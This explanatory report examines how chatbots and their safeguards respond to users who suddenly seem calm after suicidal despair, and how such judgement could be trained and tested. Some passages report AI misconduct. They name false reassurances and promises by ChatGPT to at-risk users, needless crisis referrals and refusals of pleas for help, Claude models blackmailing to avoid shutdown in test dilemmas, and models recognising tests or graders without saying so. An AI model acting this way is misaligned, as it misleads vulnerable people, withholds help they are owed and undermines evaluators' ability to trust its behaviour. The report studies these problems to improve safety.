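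A helpline banner is quick and easy to show, and it leaves the user to decide whether to seek help. It can also appear while the model continues the conversation, so the user doesn't have to choose between the assistant and the helpline. But a classifier that triggers the banner by looking for suicidal content may find none in a peaceful message, particularly in a new chat.

It is also unclear how many people act on such offers. In Knorr and Ammerman's study, the app showed a reminder of crisis services whenever someone reported suicidal thoughts. Of the 94 participants, 92 reported such thoughts at least once, but only four said they had used a crisis service during the month, though many may not have needed one. One participant said the reminders discouraged completely truthful answers because of bad past experiences, while seven others said information about available help encouraged honesty.

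NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes a case in which a helpline number was not enough. Sophie Rottenberg, 29, hid her suicidal thoughts from her therapist, her parents and her best friend but disclosed them to an older version of ChatGPT. It recommended the 988 helpline, and nobody knows whether she called. She died by suicide in February 2025. Her mother believes the chatbot kept her from opening up to other people. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins, told NPR that someone who intends to die needs to be connected to a person trained to assess suicide risk.

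Repeated helpline messages may even do harm. A user of OpenAI's forum argues in *Refusal-only safety may push acute-risk users into private escalation* that people who keep getting template replies learn "I cannot talk about this here" and take their distress elsewhere. The post includes no data, but Knorr and Ammerman's results make the argument plausible.

At least one product often refers users to crisis resources when they aren't needed. *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) reports tests of a version of ChatGPT that OpenAI launched for teenagers in August 2026. The tests were run by the Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the American family-media organisation Common Sense Media. The institute sent ChatGPT 30 messages about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). Its clinical experts judged that none of them needed a crisis resource, but ChatGPT gave one in reply to 27.

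ChatGPT also often left out a helpline when one might have helped. Psychiatrists had picked out 201 messages that called for a crisis resource. The share of replies that named a crisis line fell from 33% before the launch to 23% afterwards. On depression, it fell from 63% to 3%. But more replies encouraged the teenager to involve a trusted adult, up from 87% to 94%.

Before the launch, virtually all of ChatGPT's replies to these messages contained a question, often a check on whether the teenager was safe. Afterwards, 13% did. This is the most relevant change for sudden improvement, because an assistant that doesn't ask can't find out why someone suddenly feels better. OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between the two rounds of tests, so the teen settings may not have caused the drop.

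In one test, a user described signs of psychosis, then said it had all been a joke and asked ChatGPT to forget it. ChatGPT replied that it had removed the disclosures from memory, though it still recommended talking to an adult. People should be able to delete sensitive information about themselves, but a user who wanted to fake an improvement could use the same request to erase the history that would make the improvement look sudden. An assistant can respect the request and still ask, in the same conversation, whether the user is safe.

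### Alerts to friends and parents

OpenAI's Trusted Contact feature goes further, because it can bring in someone the user knows. To protect privacy and autonomy, OpenAI requires the user to choose the contact in advance and the contact to accept within a week. The user can also remove the contact at any time, but this lets someone who has decided to die switch the feature off.

Trusted Contact can't help people who have never heard of it. An NPR reporter, her editor and several other users had never received a message about it. A colleague then set up a new account, and ChatGPT didn't mention the feature. When she asked about it by voice, ChatGPT suggested she might be thinking of another app. OpenAI said that Trusted Contact doesn't yet work with voice, and that ChatGPT "may" suggest it to someone who types about suicidal thoughts and serious distress. The company described adoption as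 good but gave no numbers.

Suicide prevention experts told NPR they saw some promise in the idea. In focus groups run by the psychologist Ursula Whiteside, people who had been suicidal wanted a way to name someone while they were thinking clearly. Wilcox said OpenAI should ideally offer the feature to everyone before an emergency. Jennifer Lockman, who runs a suicide prevention clinic, doubted that people who had never told anyone about their suicidal thoughts would sign up, since many believe they are a burden. The user in the example, who thinks their family would manage better without them, might well be one of these people.

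Parents of teenagers can receive similar alerts if they link their account to their child's. The Youth AI Safety Institute's testers created more than a dozen new teenage accounts, linked each one to a parent account, and wrote explicitly about suicide, self-harm or disordered eating for a few minutes to an hour. No parent account received an alert. Chakarian reported this failure in October 2026.

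Accounts that testers had used for weeks produced four alerts. Two came before the August launch, one three hours and the other three days after the first serious disclosure. The other two came after the launch, each within an hour of testing on the relevant topic.

OpenAI told the institute that the accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts work, and has since added this to its help pages. Some of the test accounts had been linked for less time, but others for longer, so the delay can't explain every missing alert. According to Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026), OpenAI disputed the findings and defended its linking process.

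The institute concludes that alerts depend on a long history of worrying conversations, not on how serious any one disclosure is. Four alerts are too few to establish that. The accounts that triggered them were also paid, while the new accounts were free, so account type could be part of the explanation.

Even an alert that works may come too early to warn a parent about a sudden improvement. Neither of the two alerts sent after the launch was repeated, although the testers kept writing about the same subjects. A parent might therefore get an alert about the first bad week but none on the peaceful evening three weeks later, when their child's cheerfulness could reassure them too.

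ChatGPT also told a tester posing as a 16-year-old that it wouldn't contact their parents, even though the account was linked to a parent's. A teenager who believed this could feel betrayed when an alert arrives. On Shamblin's last night, ChatGPT had promised him that a human would take over, but according to his family's lawsuit, it doesn't appear to have such a feature. A false promise like this could leave a person in danger waiting for help that isn't coming.

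Calling the police would be an even stronger step. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) reported that OpenAI was not referring self-harm cases to law enforcement at the time, citing privacy. The fear of emergency services in Knorr and Ammerman's study suggests another reason for restraint, since users who expect a police visit might stop mentioning suicide.

Before any alert is sent, an assistant can help the user contact someone themselves. In OpenAI's Trusted Contact feature, ChatGPT suggests ways to start the conversation before reviewers decide whether to send a notification. The same approach would suit a user who is calm for no clear reason but admits to still having some suicidal thoughts. The assistant could ask who they would most like to have with them tonight and offer to help write a message, such as "I've had a rough few weeks. Could you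 come over?" The user decides whether to send it. A friend who comes over can notice much that the assistant can't.

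## How could a model be trained to make this judgement?

A model usually learns from examples labelled right or wrong. But when a user writes "I feel at peace now" and closes the window, the developer almost never finds out whether they recovered or died the following week. Even a complete record would contain few deaths, about 20 among 100,000 users who brightened in a week, using the earlier illustrative figures. Developers therefore need a substitute for real outcomes, such as clinicians' judgements of conversations or simulated users whose state of mind the developer sets in advance.

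### What clinicians' ratings can teach

A clinician reading a transcript can judge whether a reply was kind, clear and proportionate, and a model can learn these qualities from enough ratings. But the clinician knows no more than the model about whether the user had decided to die, so a model trained on clinicians' ratings of danger would learn their suspicions, including the unproven belief that people are in more danger when they start to improve.

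Clinicians also disagree about what a good reply is. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, asked three psychiatrists to rate 360 AI replies to invented mental health messages on eight qualities, such as empathy and likelihood of harm. Although the psychiatrists first practised together for 90 minutes, their agreement ranged from 0.09 to 0.30 across the eight qualities, where 1 is perfect and anything below 0.40 counts as poor. They disagreed more about replies on suicide than about replies on ADHD.

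The disagreement was systematic. One psychiatrist wanted an explicit reminder that the user was talking to a machine, and so gave 92% of replies 2 out of 5 for how clearly they stated the limits of AI. Another was satisfied if the reply suggested professional help and was not presented as therapy. Their average scores were 2.1 and 3.8, and a model trained on the midpoint would follow a standard that neither psychiatrist held.

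A more specific scoring guide may help. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), clinicians sorted chatbot behaviour into categories such as "Best Practice" and "High Potential for Harm", and their agreement was about 0.77. An AI judge agreed with them almost as well (0.76). In 4.5% of 1,350 paired ratings, the AI judge missed a high potential for harm that the clinician had seen, and in 3.9% it saw one that the clinician had not. Part of the gap between the two studies may come from how they measured agreement. Consistent ratings make training easier, but clinicians who agree about a reply can still be wrong about the user.

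### What simulated users can teach

A simulated user is a language model that plays a person with a set history and state of mind, which the developer knows but the model being trained does not. If the simulated person has decided to die, and the model congratulates them on feeling better and ends the conversation, the developer can tell that this was a mistake, however sensible the reply looked. Training with simulated users can therefore teach a model which questions reveal a hidden danger.

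A model can't learn from invented scenarios how often people who suddenly seem calm have decided to die, or what real people in that state write, because the developer makes up both. If the scenario writers always have such people give away a guitar, the model will learn to treat giving away a guitar as the warning sign.

### A training loop

Schmidgall, Strother and colleagues (2026), in *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake*, used simulated patients to train Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, to conduct a first psychiatric interview. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model writes replies, receives scores for them, and is updated to make high-scoring replies more likely. Their training loop has five steps.

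1. **Write a history and a hidden state.** A larger model wrote 48,243 psychiatric cases, each with a diagnosis, a personality and facts that the patient would reveal only if asked well. Some patients were concealing a crisis.
2. **Start the conversation.** Another model played the patient. It began with a random mood and a random degree of candour, such as "truthful", "withholds" or "downplays".
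3. **Let the model reply.** After each reply, the simulator judged how well the model had listened and asked, updated the patient's mood and candour, and only then wrote the patient's answer. The same question could get a denial from a wary patient and an admission from a trusting one.
4. **Score the conversation.** The larger model that had written the cases read the whole exchange, rated its quality and subtracted penalties for dangerous mistakes.
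5. **Update the model.** The researchers ran each case several times and compared every conversation with the average for that case. If four attempts scored 2, 1, 1 and −2, the average would be 0.5, so the update would make the first three approaches more likely and the last one less likely.

The researchers then tested the model on 256 difficult simulated cases. It failed to escalate an emergency in 30.5% of cases before training and 12.9% afterwards. It failed to notice or ask about signs of acute harm in 10.9% of cases before training and 6.2% afterwards. The remaining failures to escalate were most notable when patients hid a crisis behind physical complaints. Schmidgall and colleagues point out that a filter on the model's output can't catch such a failure when the mistake was not asking a question.

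Thirty-two psychiatrists also tested the model by playing patients in 60 cases, and 15 others graded the transcripts one at a time without knowing which model had produced them. The trained model scored higher than the original in 46 of the 60 cases. This is good evidence that skills learned from simulated patients can carry over to conversations with humans, although psychiatrists may play patients in an unusually orderly way.

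But the simulation exaggerated the gain. The standardised effect was about three times as large with simulated patients and an AI judge (2.11) as with human ones (0.71). The simulation also barely predicted which cases would improve most with human patients and raters (a correlation of 0.09). One model family wrote the cases and scored the conversations, so the trained model may partly have learned to produce whatever that family scores highly. When a model from OpenAI scored the conversations instead, the advantage shrank from 0.270 to 0.165 on a scale from 0 to 1.

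The trained model also sent psychiatrists a median of 60 messages per interview, compared with 8 for the original. That may suit an intake interview, but a user who has just reported a good evening won't exchange that many messages. A training case for sudden improvement would need three weeks of dated messages ending with a calm one, and a reward for learning a lot from one or two questions.

### Patients who under-report

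*Honesty-Aware Multi-Agent Framework for High-Fidelity Synthetic Data Generation* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents 377 psychiatric interviews with simulated patients who might conceal symptoms, exaggerate them or answer frankly. Each patient had hidden levels of trust and stress between 0 and 1. Empathy raised trust, and pressure raised stress, which made the patient more evasive and more likely to contradict themselves.

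The interviewer, also a language model, kept a running suspicion score. It asked probing questions when the score was above a set threshold and otherwise continued the interview as normal. It gained more trust than an interviewer that only worked through a questionnaire, and it judged severity correctly more often (76% against 50%).

However, it recognised only 41% of the healthy patients (about 16 of 39) and often classed the others as mildly ill. Zhang and colleagues argue that erring towards safety is desirable in screening. In a chat service, the same tendency would mean doubting most people who really had recovered. They also report that the system identified 86.8% of conditions correctly, but their results for the separate conditions imply about 69%.

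### Scoring the replies

The scores in step 4 determine what the model learns. If it earns points only for catching people in danger, it scores best by suspecting everyone, because false alarms aren't penalized. A model rewarded for pleasing users does best by congratulating them. Someone who is recovering will usually enjoy "That's wonderful!", but someone who has decided to die and wants no questions may rate it just as highly.

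Anthropic has described a related trade-off. It asked its models to continue older conversations, some of which had already turned sycophantic. Claude Haiku 4.5, which it had trained to push back more, corrected course 37% of the time, compared with 10% for Claude Opus 4.5. But testers sometimes found Haiku's pushback excessive.

A better scheme would penalise three mistakes separately. In a hypothetical example, 1,000 simulated users become calm after weeks of despair without saying why, and 10 of them have decided to die. The model loses 100 points for missing a danger, 5 for raising a needless alarm, and 2 for failing to ask a question that the history called for. We assume, as before, that half of those in danger would deny it when asked. The table uses these invented penalties to compare the three policies from the previous section.

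| Policy | Missed danger | Needless alarm | Question never asked | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Welcome and move on | −1,000 | 0 | −2,000 | −3,000 |
| Treat as a warning | 0 | −4,950 | −2,000 | −6,950 |
| Welcome and ask | −500 | 0 | 0 | −500 |

With the first column alone, treating every calm message as a warning would win. With all three, asking wins easily.

Without the third penalty, for failing to ask, asking would still score higher overall than cheering, but the model would learn this slowly. The training loop compares conversations about the same case. In the 990 of 1,000 cases where the user is recovering, cheering and asking would both score zero, so the model would learn nothing from comparing them. If the scorer also rewarded warmth, those cases might even teach the model not to ask. Penalizing the missing question makes every case useful. It also bases the score on what the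 model could see, since congratulating someone without asking is the same mistake whether or not that person turns out to be safe.

The penalty should apply only when the history gives a reason to ask. In version A, where the user has explained that a new treatment is working, the model should lose points for asking about suicide. Otherwise it would learn to ask whenever a user reports feeling better.

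Schmidgall and colleagues' scheme separately penalizes two of the three mistakes. A perfect conversation earns 3 points, and the model loses 2 points for a missed sign of acute harm and 1.5 for a missed critical question. The scheme has no separate penalty for a needless alarm, although one of the 28 items in the quality rating covers whether the model judged the urgency correctly. That imbalance is reasonable if a clinician will review the interview, as the researchers recommend, but it would be risky in a chat where the user receives the alarm directly.

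The mix of cases matters as much as the penalties. Developers will want many dangerous cases, because a model can't learn much from 10 in 1,000. But if 500 of the 1,000 users had decided to die, the best policy would change. Asking would lose 25,000 points because 250 of those users would deny their decision, while treating every improvement as a warning sign would lose only 4,500. The model would learn to raise the alarm because simulated users were in danger far more often than real ones.

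Developers can correct for this by giving each dangerous case less weight in the update (0.02 in this example) and each safe case more (1.98). That restores the totals in the table. Choosing the weights requires an estimate of how often real users in this position are in danger, which nobody has measured well.

Schmidgall and colleagues warn that a model rewarded for getting people to talk could learn manipulative shortcuts. For instance, it might find that simulated users confess when it says a lie would hurt it. The scorer should penalise such tactics even when they uncover a real danger.

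### Teaching the reasons

A model trained on 1,000 versions of "I feel at peace now" might handle that sentence well but miss "Anyway, enough about me, I'm good now." Research on a different kind of misbehaviour suggests how to avoid this problem.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes tests in which a Claude model faces a fictional dilemma and can act badly, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of them. Training it on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the assistant behaved well reduced the rate only to 15%. When the example replies also explained the values behind the choice, the rate fell to about 3%.

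They then tried training data that was less like the test, a "difficult advice" dataset in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave thoughtful advice. This improved the test score as much as a set of test-like dilemmas 28 times its size. It also improved the model's results on a separate, broader audit of its behaviour, which the test-like dilemmas had not done. The quality of the explanations mattered a lot. When the researchers left out a step in which Claude rewrote each reply to better fit its written principles, misbehaviour rose from about 1% to 19%.

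For sudden improvement, the equivalent might be a conversation where a woman asks whether she can stop worrying about her brother, who was desperate last week and is cheerful today. The assistant would explain that he is probably recovering, that one good day can't confirm it, and that she can be pleased for him and still ask him how he is. A model that learned those reasons might apply them to users who write about themselves in different words.

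The analogy is limited because blackmail is plainly wrong, whereas the right reply to a calm user depends on weighing uncertain evidence. A mistaken reason also does more damage when a model applies it more widely. A model taught that "calm after despair means a decision to die" could apply this to every recovering user, including many whom a model trained on a single phrase would have left alone.

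### What happens inside a model

A model can recognise danger and still reply badly. In *Risk and Refusal*, Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues (2026) gave eight language models social media posts about suicide and self-harm. The posts came alone, with a label describing their content, with a response protocol written with clinicians, or with both. An AI judge then checked the replies for refusals and 29 possible faults, such as ignoring the person's distress or giving inaccurate information.

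The label made models more willing to engage, but not safer. On posts from a Reddit forum about suicide, the label raised the share of Llama-3.1-8B's replies with at least one fault from 55.5% to 71.8%. The protocol reduced faults significantly in 22 of 24 comparisons. With both the label and the protocol, every model had faults in fewer than 4% of its replies to the Reddit posts.

The researchers also looked at activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text. They averaged the activations over ordinary harmful requests, none about suicide, and subtracted the average for harmless requests. The result is a "refusal direction", a pattern that grows stronger when a model is about to refuse. In the two models that refused most, this pattern also predicted which suicidal posts they would refuse. These models may therefore have been treating some pleas for help much as they treat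 harmful requests.

Removing the pattern nearly eliminated explicit refusals but made the replies worse. On a set of Reddit posts chosen to include many that drew refusals, the share of Phi-4-mini's replies with a fault rose from 44.7% to 71.4%, and fewer replies mentioned suicide or self-harm. When the researchers instead gave the model the protocol and artificially restored part of the pattern, some refusals returned, but only 3.7% of replies had a fault, so the protocol had evidently done more than make the model willing to talk.

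Training a model only to detect suspicious calm, or only to stop refusing, would therefore leave out what matters most to the user. The study used single posts, mostly small models and an AI judge, so it can't show how a model would handle a calm message after weeks of despair.

### What the companies say they do

OpenAI writes guides that describe ideal and undesired replies in sensitive conversations, and clinicians write example answers and rate the models' replies. After an October 2025 update, an automated test scored 91% of GPT-5's replies in difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm as compliant with the guides, up from 77%. These scores measure agreement with OpenAI's own view of a good reply.

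Anthropic also uses reinforcement learning. It bases rewards partly on people's preferences between replies and partly on data it generates from its own idea of Claude's character, with advice from in-house experts. The character data could offset the preference data's tendency to reward flattery, if that character is willing to question good news.

Neither company says how heavily it penalises a missed danger compared with a needless alarm. Training also does not always improve a model's replies. When Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in 2026, it reported that some replies about suicide and self-harm were worse than those of earlier models. It largely fixed the problem by changing the system prompt, the instructions Claude receives before each conversation on Claude's own website, and planned to address it in training for later models. Goel and colleagues' results suggest that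 written instructions can work well. But a business that builds its own product on Claude writes its own instructions, so its users would depend more on what the model had learned in training.

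## How could the judgement be tested?

A model could learn a good reply to "I feel at peace now" without learning to take the preceding weeks into account. Testers could check for this by sending the same message after different histories and seeing whether the replies differ in the right way. Most current tests of how chatbots handle suicide instead measure how a model responds as a simulated user reveals that they are in danger.

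### What current tests measure

VERA-MH is an open-source test from the mental health company Spring Health in which a simulated user talks to the chatbot and an AI judge scores the conversation. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, each simulated user had one of four risk levels, from none to immediate, and one of three levels of disclosure, from vague hints to plain statements. The judge scored whether the chatbot detected possible risk, asked about it, guided the user to human care, kept the conversation supportive and respected the limits of AI.

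In half of the 90 conversations, the judge found a high potential for harm because the chatbot had not confirmed whether the user was having suicidal thoughts or was unsafe. The judge's agreement with the clinicians' consensus was 0.81, where 1 is perfect.

The simulated users were less reliable. Clinicians who read the conversations identified the intended risk level in 71.6% of their ratings, but the intended level of disclosure in only 36.5%, close to the one-third expected from guessing among three levels. The test therefore shows little about how chatbots respond to guarded users, who matter most when an improvement might be faked.

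In *VERA-MH*, Belli, Bentley and colleagues (2026) describe a newer version with 100 simulated users, 10 of whom are at no risk. They recommend two conversations per user, so only 20 conversations could produce a false alarm. Each false alarm would change the false-alarm rate by five percentage points.

*K-Bench* (Vowels, Vowels and colleagues, 2026) tested 33 models in 125 configurations on 200 simulated cases, 40 of them with no risk. Scores for clinical judgement averaged 99.8 out of 100. Scores for exploring risk, which includes asking about its nature and urgency, averaged 79.9 and ranged from 22.1 to 93.1. Instructions to behave more like a therapist lowered the combined risk score in 37 of 61 comparisons, though the average effect was close to zero. Testers therefore need to check the exact combination of model and instructions that users will get.

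*Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (Judd, Vaz and colleagues, 2025), a study from UL Research Institutes and Sentio University, looked at whether a model keeps the conversation open. In the study, 43 therapists and trainees played five fictional clients. Each client revealed seven risk factors, such as hopelessness or a past suicide attempt, one per message. The participants put each message into their own words, sent it to the open-source model OLMo-2-32b, and marked what the reply contained. This produced 829 annotated replies.

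The model almost always expressed empathy, but invited the client to keep talking in only 14% of replies. As the risk factors accumulated, it became more likely to name the risk but less likely to invite the client to say more. When a client mentioned past self-harm in the seventh message, the estimated chance of an invitation was 0.8%, about a sixth of the chance in the first message. When a user's calm is unexplained, an assistant that recognises danger needs to find out more about it. Judd and colleagues tested only one model, so other models may behave differently.

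### Anthropic's tests

Anthropic published results from three kinds of test in December 2025. The first uses single messages, and the second uses longer conversations. In the third, the model continues a real conversation that an older model had sometimes handled badly. The table shows how often each model responded appropriately.

| Model | Single message with clear risk | Longer conversation | Real conversation, continued |
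|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 97.2% | 56% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.7% | 78% | 73% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.6% | 86% | 91% |

Opus 4.1 did almost as well as its successors on single messages but far worse on conversations. Testing only single messages would have missed this difference. It also can't test how a model judges sudden improvement, which depends on what the user said earlier.

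These scores are now a year old and are hard to compare with later ones. *Section 8*, an online summary of Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model scored 94% in longer conversations about suicide and self-harm, compared with 64% for Opus 4.6. It links the improvement to updated graders that also check for crisis referrals. This change may explain why Opus 4.6 appears to have done worse than the older Opus 4.5.

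Anthropic now publishes such results in system cards, its reports on the abilities and safety of new models. In the card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, it reported that replies about suicide and self-harm had become worse, a problem it largely fixed through the system prompt. Yet Fable 5 had the highest combined risk score in K-Bench (96.1). Both results can be true because Anthropic compared the model with earlier Claude models and used different conversations from those in K-Bench.

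Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that safety results were mixed overall and that the models handled longer conversations about as well as Mythos 5 did. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 describes its mental health results as comparable to those of Opus 5. A model's average score can stay level even if the model gets better at responding to open distress and worse at responding to sudden calm. The results also go out of date quickly. Anthropic replaced Fable 5.1 after ten weeks, as it announced in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

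### Calm after despair is missing

None of the published accounts of VERA-MH, the UL study and Anthropic's December 2025 tests describes a user who becomes calm after weeks of despair. VERA-MH sets each user's risk level in advance and judges every conversation separately. The clients in the UL study reveal another risk factor with each message, so their situation keeps looking worse. Vowels and colleagues describe risks that emerge, escalate or overlap within one conversation, but they keep their cases private, so outsiders can't check whether any include a sudden improvement.

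*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (2026) reports a "recovery" pattern among 810 simulated conversations, in which the chatbot's worrying behaviour increased and then declined. The term does not refer to users feeling better.

Adding such a user to an existing test might not be enough, because the scoring could miss the possible risk. In *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026), a judge gives each user message one of five risk levels, starting at "None", and then decides whether the chatbot recognised the risk. If the judge rated the peaceful message "None", a chatbot that only congratulated the user would not be marked down. VERA-MH marks a conversation as "Not Relevant" when the judge sees no risk in it, so a peaceful message in a new chat would not count towards the results.

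*Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (2026) uses a more suitable method. Psychologists rated each message in light of the conversation before it, and the scoring separates replies that did too little from those that did too much. The safety system being tested and the psychologists first detected risk at the same message in only 55.3% of 264 unsafe conversations.

### A matched-conversation test

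A better test would use matched sets of four conversations. Every conversation in a set ends with the same message, such as "I feel at peace now, everything is sorted", and only the history differs.

| History | Good first reply | Error to count |
|---|---|---|
| Three weeks of questions about a house move | Share the user's relief | Needless alarm |
| Despair, then a new treatment and better sleep | Welcome the change and show interest in its cause | Needless alarm |
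| Despair, with no cause for the change | Ask what has changed, and ask about suicide | Missed danger |
| Despair, then gifts and goodbyes | Mention the gifts and goodbyes, and ask about suicide | Missed danger |

A needless alarm here means asking about suicide or urging crisis help when there is no reason to in the history. A missed danger means not asking about suicide when there is such a reason.

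The new treatment and the goodbyes have to appear in earlier messages, because otherwise the last message would reveal the answer. The last message should be worded differently from set to set, and therapists could write these variations, as they did in the UL study.

Testers should also write the conversation histories in advance rather than have a simulated user improvise them, since VERA-MH's simulated users often disclosed more or less than intended. The drawback is that the model will treat the assistant's earlier replies as its own. Anthropic notes that a model tends to stay consistent with such replies, so they should be neither alarmed nor full of praise.

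After the model's first reply, a simulated user with a hidden state of mind could continue the conversation for a few messages. Testers could then check whether the model offers help to a user who has decided to die and accepts a credible explanation from one who is recovering.

### A worked example

Suppose testers write 100 matched sets of four conversations and try three hypothetical models on them. The words-only model does not use the history. The suspicious model treats nearly everyone who has been in despair as at risk. The selective model takes into account what happened before the calm message. The table shows how many of each model's 100 replies to each history contain a direct question about suicide.

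| History | Should the model ask? | Words-only | Suspicious | Selective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House move | No | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Despair, credible cause | No | 50 | 80 | 10 |
| Despair, no cause | Yes | 50 | 90 | 70 |
| Despair, gifts and goodbyes | Yes | 50 | 98 | 90 |
| **Dangers caught (sensitivity)** | | 50% | 94% | 80% |
| **Needless alarms** | | 50% | 40% | 5% |

The words-only model handles half the conversations correctly, but it never gets a whole set right, because it treats all four histories alike. The suspicious model can get at most 20 sets right, since it asks needlessly in 80. The selective model gets between 50 and 70 right, depending on how many of its mistakes fall in the same sets. The share of sets a model gets entirely right is therefore a good measure of whether it uses the history.

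It is harder to compare the suspicious and selective models on danger alone. The suspicious model catches more, but it also raises eight times as many needless alarms. To compare them fairly, testers could have each model rate its concern from 0 to 10 in every conversation and then choose the cut-off that produces the same false-alarm rate for both. The suspicious model's ratings might look like this:

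| Lowest rating that counts as an alarm | Needless alarms, out of 200 | Dangers caught, out of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 80 (40%) | 188 (94%) |
| 5 | 30 (15%) | 164 (82%) |
| 7 | 10 (5%) | 124 (62%) |

At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the suspicious model catches 62% of the dangers and the selective model catches 80%. The suspicious model scored higher in the first table because it asked almost everyone with a bad history. If it had caught 85% at the same false-alarm rate, it would be the better judge, and its developers might only need to instruct it to be less cautious. A model's ratings may not match how it replies, so testers should report both.

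Even a 5% rate of needless alarms may be too high. All ten of the selective model's needless alarms were for people with a credible reason for feeling better, so the rate for that group is 10%. In the earlier illustration, about 60,000 of a million distressed users brightened for a credible reason each week, so 6,000 of them would get a needless question about suicide. The 5% estimate is also imprecise, since ten alarms in 200 conversations are compatible with a true rate between about 3% and 9%.

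The test results should not include the share of alarms that are correct, because half of the test conversations call for a question about suicide, far more than in ordinary use.

### Repeat runs and separate chats

A language model can answer the same message differently each time, so testers should run every conversation several times. Suppose a model asks about suicide in 80% of the runs where it should. It might always ask in 80 of 100 conversations and never in the other 20, in which case it always misses certain kinds of user. Or it might have an 80% chance of asking in every conversation, so it could miss any user. With five runs each, the first model would ask every time in 80% of conversations and the second in only about 33% (0.8⁵). The first needs training on the user histories it misses, while the second needs to ask more consistently.

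Testers should also run each set with the history in earlier chats and the peaceful message in a new one. If the service carries nothing over between chats, all four conversations give the model identical input, so it can do no better than the words-only model. If a model catches 80% of dangers within one chat but 45% across chats, at the same false-alarm rate, its main problem is memory rather than judgement.

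VERA-MH and K-Bench cannot make this comparison because they test single conversations with the underlying model, without the memory features of a finished product. OpenAI's May 2026 results cover separate chats, so testing across chats is feasible. Another version of the test could place the despair two months before the peaceful message, with ordinary chats in between, to check that the model no longer asks about suicide.

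### Disagreement between clinicians

Somebody has to decide which histories call for a question about suicide, and clinicians won't always agree. In K-Bench, pairs of clinicians rated a simulated user's suicide risk at the same level 65.7% of the time, and they agreed 83.3% of the time on how well the chatbot had explored that risk. When VERA-MH's clinicians disagreed, the most common split was between "Best Practice" and "High Potential for Harm", the two ends of the scale.

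The matched test should therefore use a narrow question, "Would you ask this person about suicide now?" Several clinicians could answer it for each history before seeing any model's reply. If nearly all agree, their answer becomes the standard. If they split three to two, testers should report those cases separately and count neither asking nor not asking as an error. Discarding these cases would make the test easier where it matters most, because clinicians are most likely to split over despair followed by unexplained calm.

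### Automated graders

Human graders cannot read thousands of replies for every new model, but automated graders make errors too. Belli, Bentley and colleagues (2025) found in *VERA-MH Concept Paper* that their first automated grader was more lenient than clinicians and matched them only 41% of the time on how well a chatbot had probed for suicide risk. Later graders caught 77% to 85% of clinicians' "high potential for harm" ratings. A grader that catches 80% of harmful replies would miss 8 out of 40, making the model look safer than it is.

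Vowels and colleagues report that their judge matched the clinicians' consensus on 94.2% of items, while pairs of clinicians matched each other on 89.4%. They conclude that the judge applied the scoring guide more consistently than individual clinicians did. But a consensus is easier to match than an individual, because it cancels out some individual mistakes. If every clinician is right 90% of the time on a yes-or-no item, and their mistakes are independent, two clinicians will agree 82% of the time. A judge with the same 90% accuracy and independent mistakes will agree with the majority of three clinicians 88% of the time. That gap of about six points is larger than the 4.8-point gap in K-Bench.

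The matched test can simplify grading by showing the grader only the reply and asking simple questions, such as whether the reply asks directly about suicide or gives a crisis line number. A program would then compare the answers with the clinicians' standard for that history. A grader that doesn't know the history can't use the user's apparent happiness to excuse a reply that didn't ask about suicide. Belli and colleagues found that a sequence of mostly yes-or-no questions made ratings more consistent.

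### Models that recognise a test

A model that detects a test may behave more carefully than it would with a real user. Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 includes a review of "verbalized grader awareness", meaning signs in the model's written reasoning that it is considering a grader. But Anthropic also found that Mythos 5.1 was unusually good at controlling the content of its reasoning, so a model may detect a test without mentioning it.

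The matched design offers some protection against a model that becomes more cautious whenever a conversation looks like a test. Such a model would also ask about suicide when the person's improvement had a credible cause, which would raise its false-alarm rate. A model that had learned the test's design could still work out the expected answers from the histories, so most of the sets should stay secret. Vowels and colleagues keep their cases private for this reason. Belli and colleagues publish VERA-MH's simulated users so that anyone can inspect and improve them, and accept that developers could tailor a model to them.

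Realistic histories, with spelling mistakes and everyday requests among the despair, would also make the test harder to detect. In K-Bench, the simulated users' language overlapped substantially with that of real people talking to an AI, but the comparison included only conversations without risk, so it doesn't show that simulated despair or relief is realistic.

### Checking the results against real use

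Real conversations could show whether the test predicts how a model behaves outside it. Anthropic's third kind of test already uses conversations that users shared anonymously through a feedback button. These users may not be typical, though, and someone who has decided to die is unlikely to rate a reply.

A company could instead search its own records, inside a secure system, for chats in which calm follows despair. An automated grader would note whether the history contained a cause for the calm or a farewell, whether the model asked about suicide, and whether the user answered, objected or left. The company would publish only totals, leaving out groups small enough to identify someone. If the model asked about suicide needlessly in 10% of the test conversations but 25% of similar real ones, the histories written for the test were probably less ambiguous than real ones.

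*Beyond Simulations* (2026) similarly used an automated judge on real conversations with Ash, an AI therapist. The judge's instructions warned that false positives are "deeply harmful", but also that a person can deny or play down a real danger. The judge could also receive conversations that the service's own detector had not flagged. These are essential for finding missed dangers, since reviewing flagged conversations can reveal only false alarms.

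If reviewers checked a random sample of 3,000 unflagged chats and found no missed danger, the true rate of missed danger could still be as high as about 1 in 1,000. The sample would also contain very few sudden improvements. Reviewers would learn more by selecting chats in which the user had expressed despair earlier, whether or not the last message had worried anyone.
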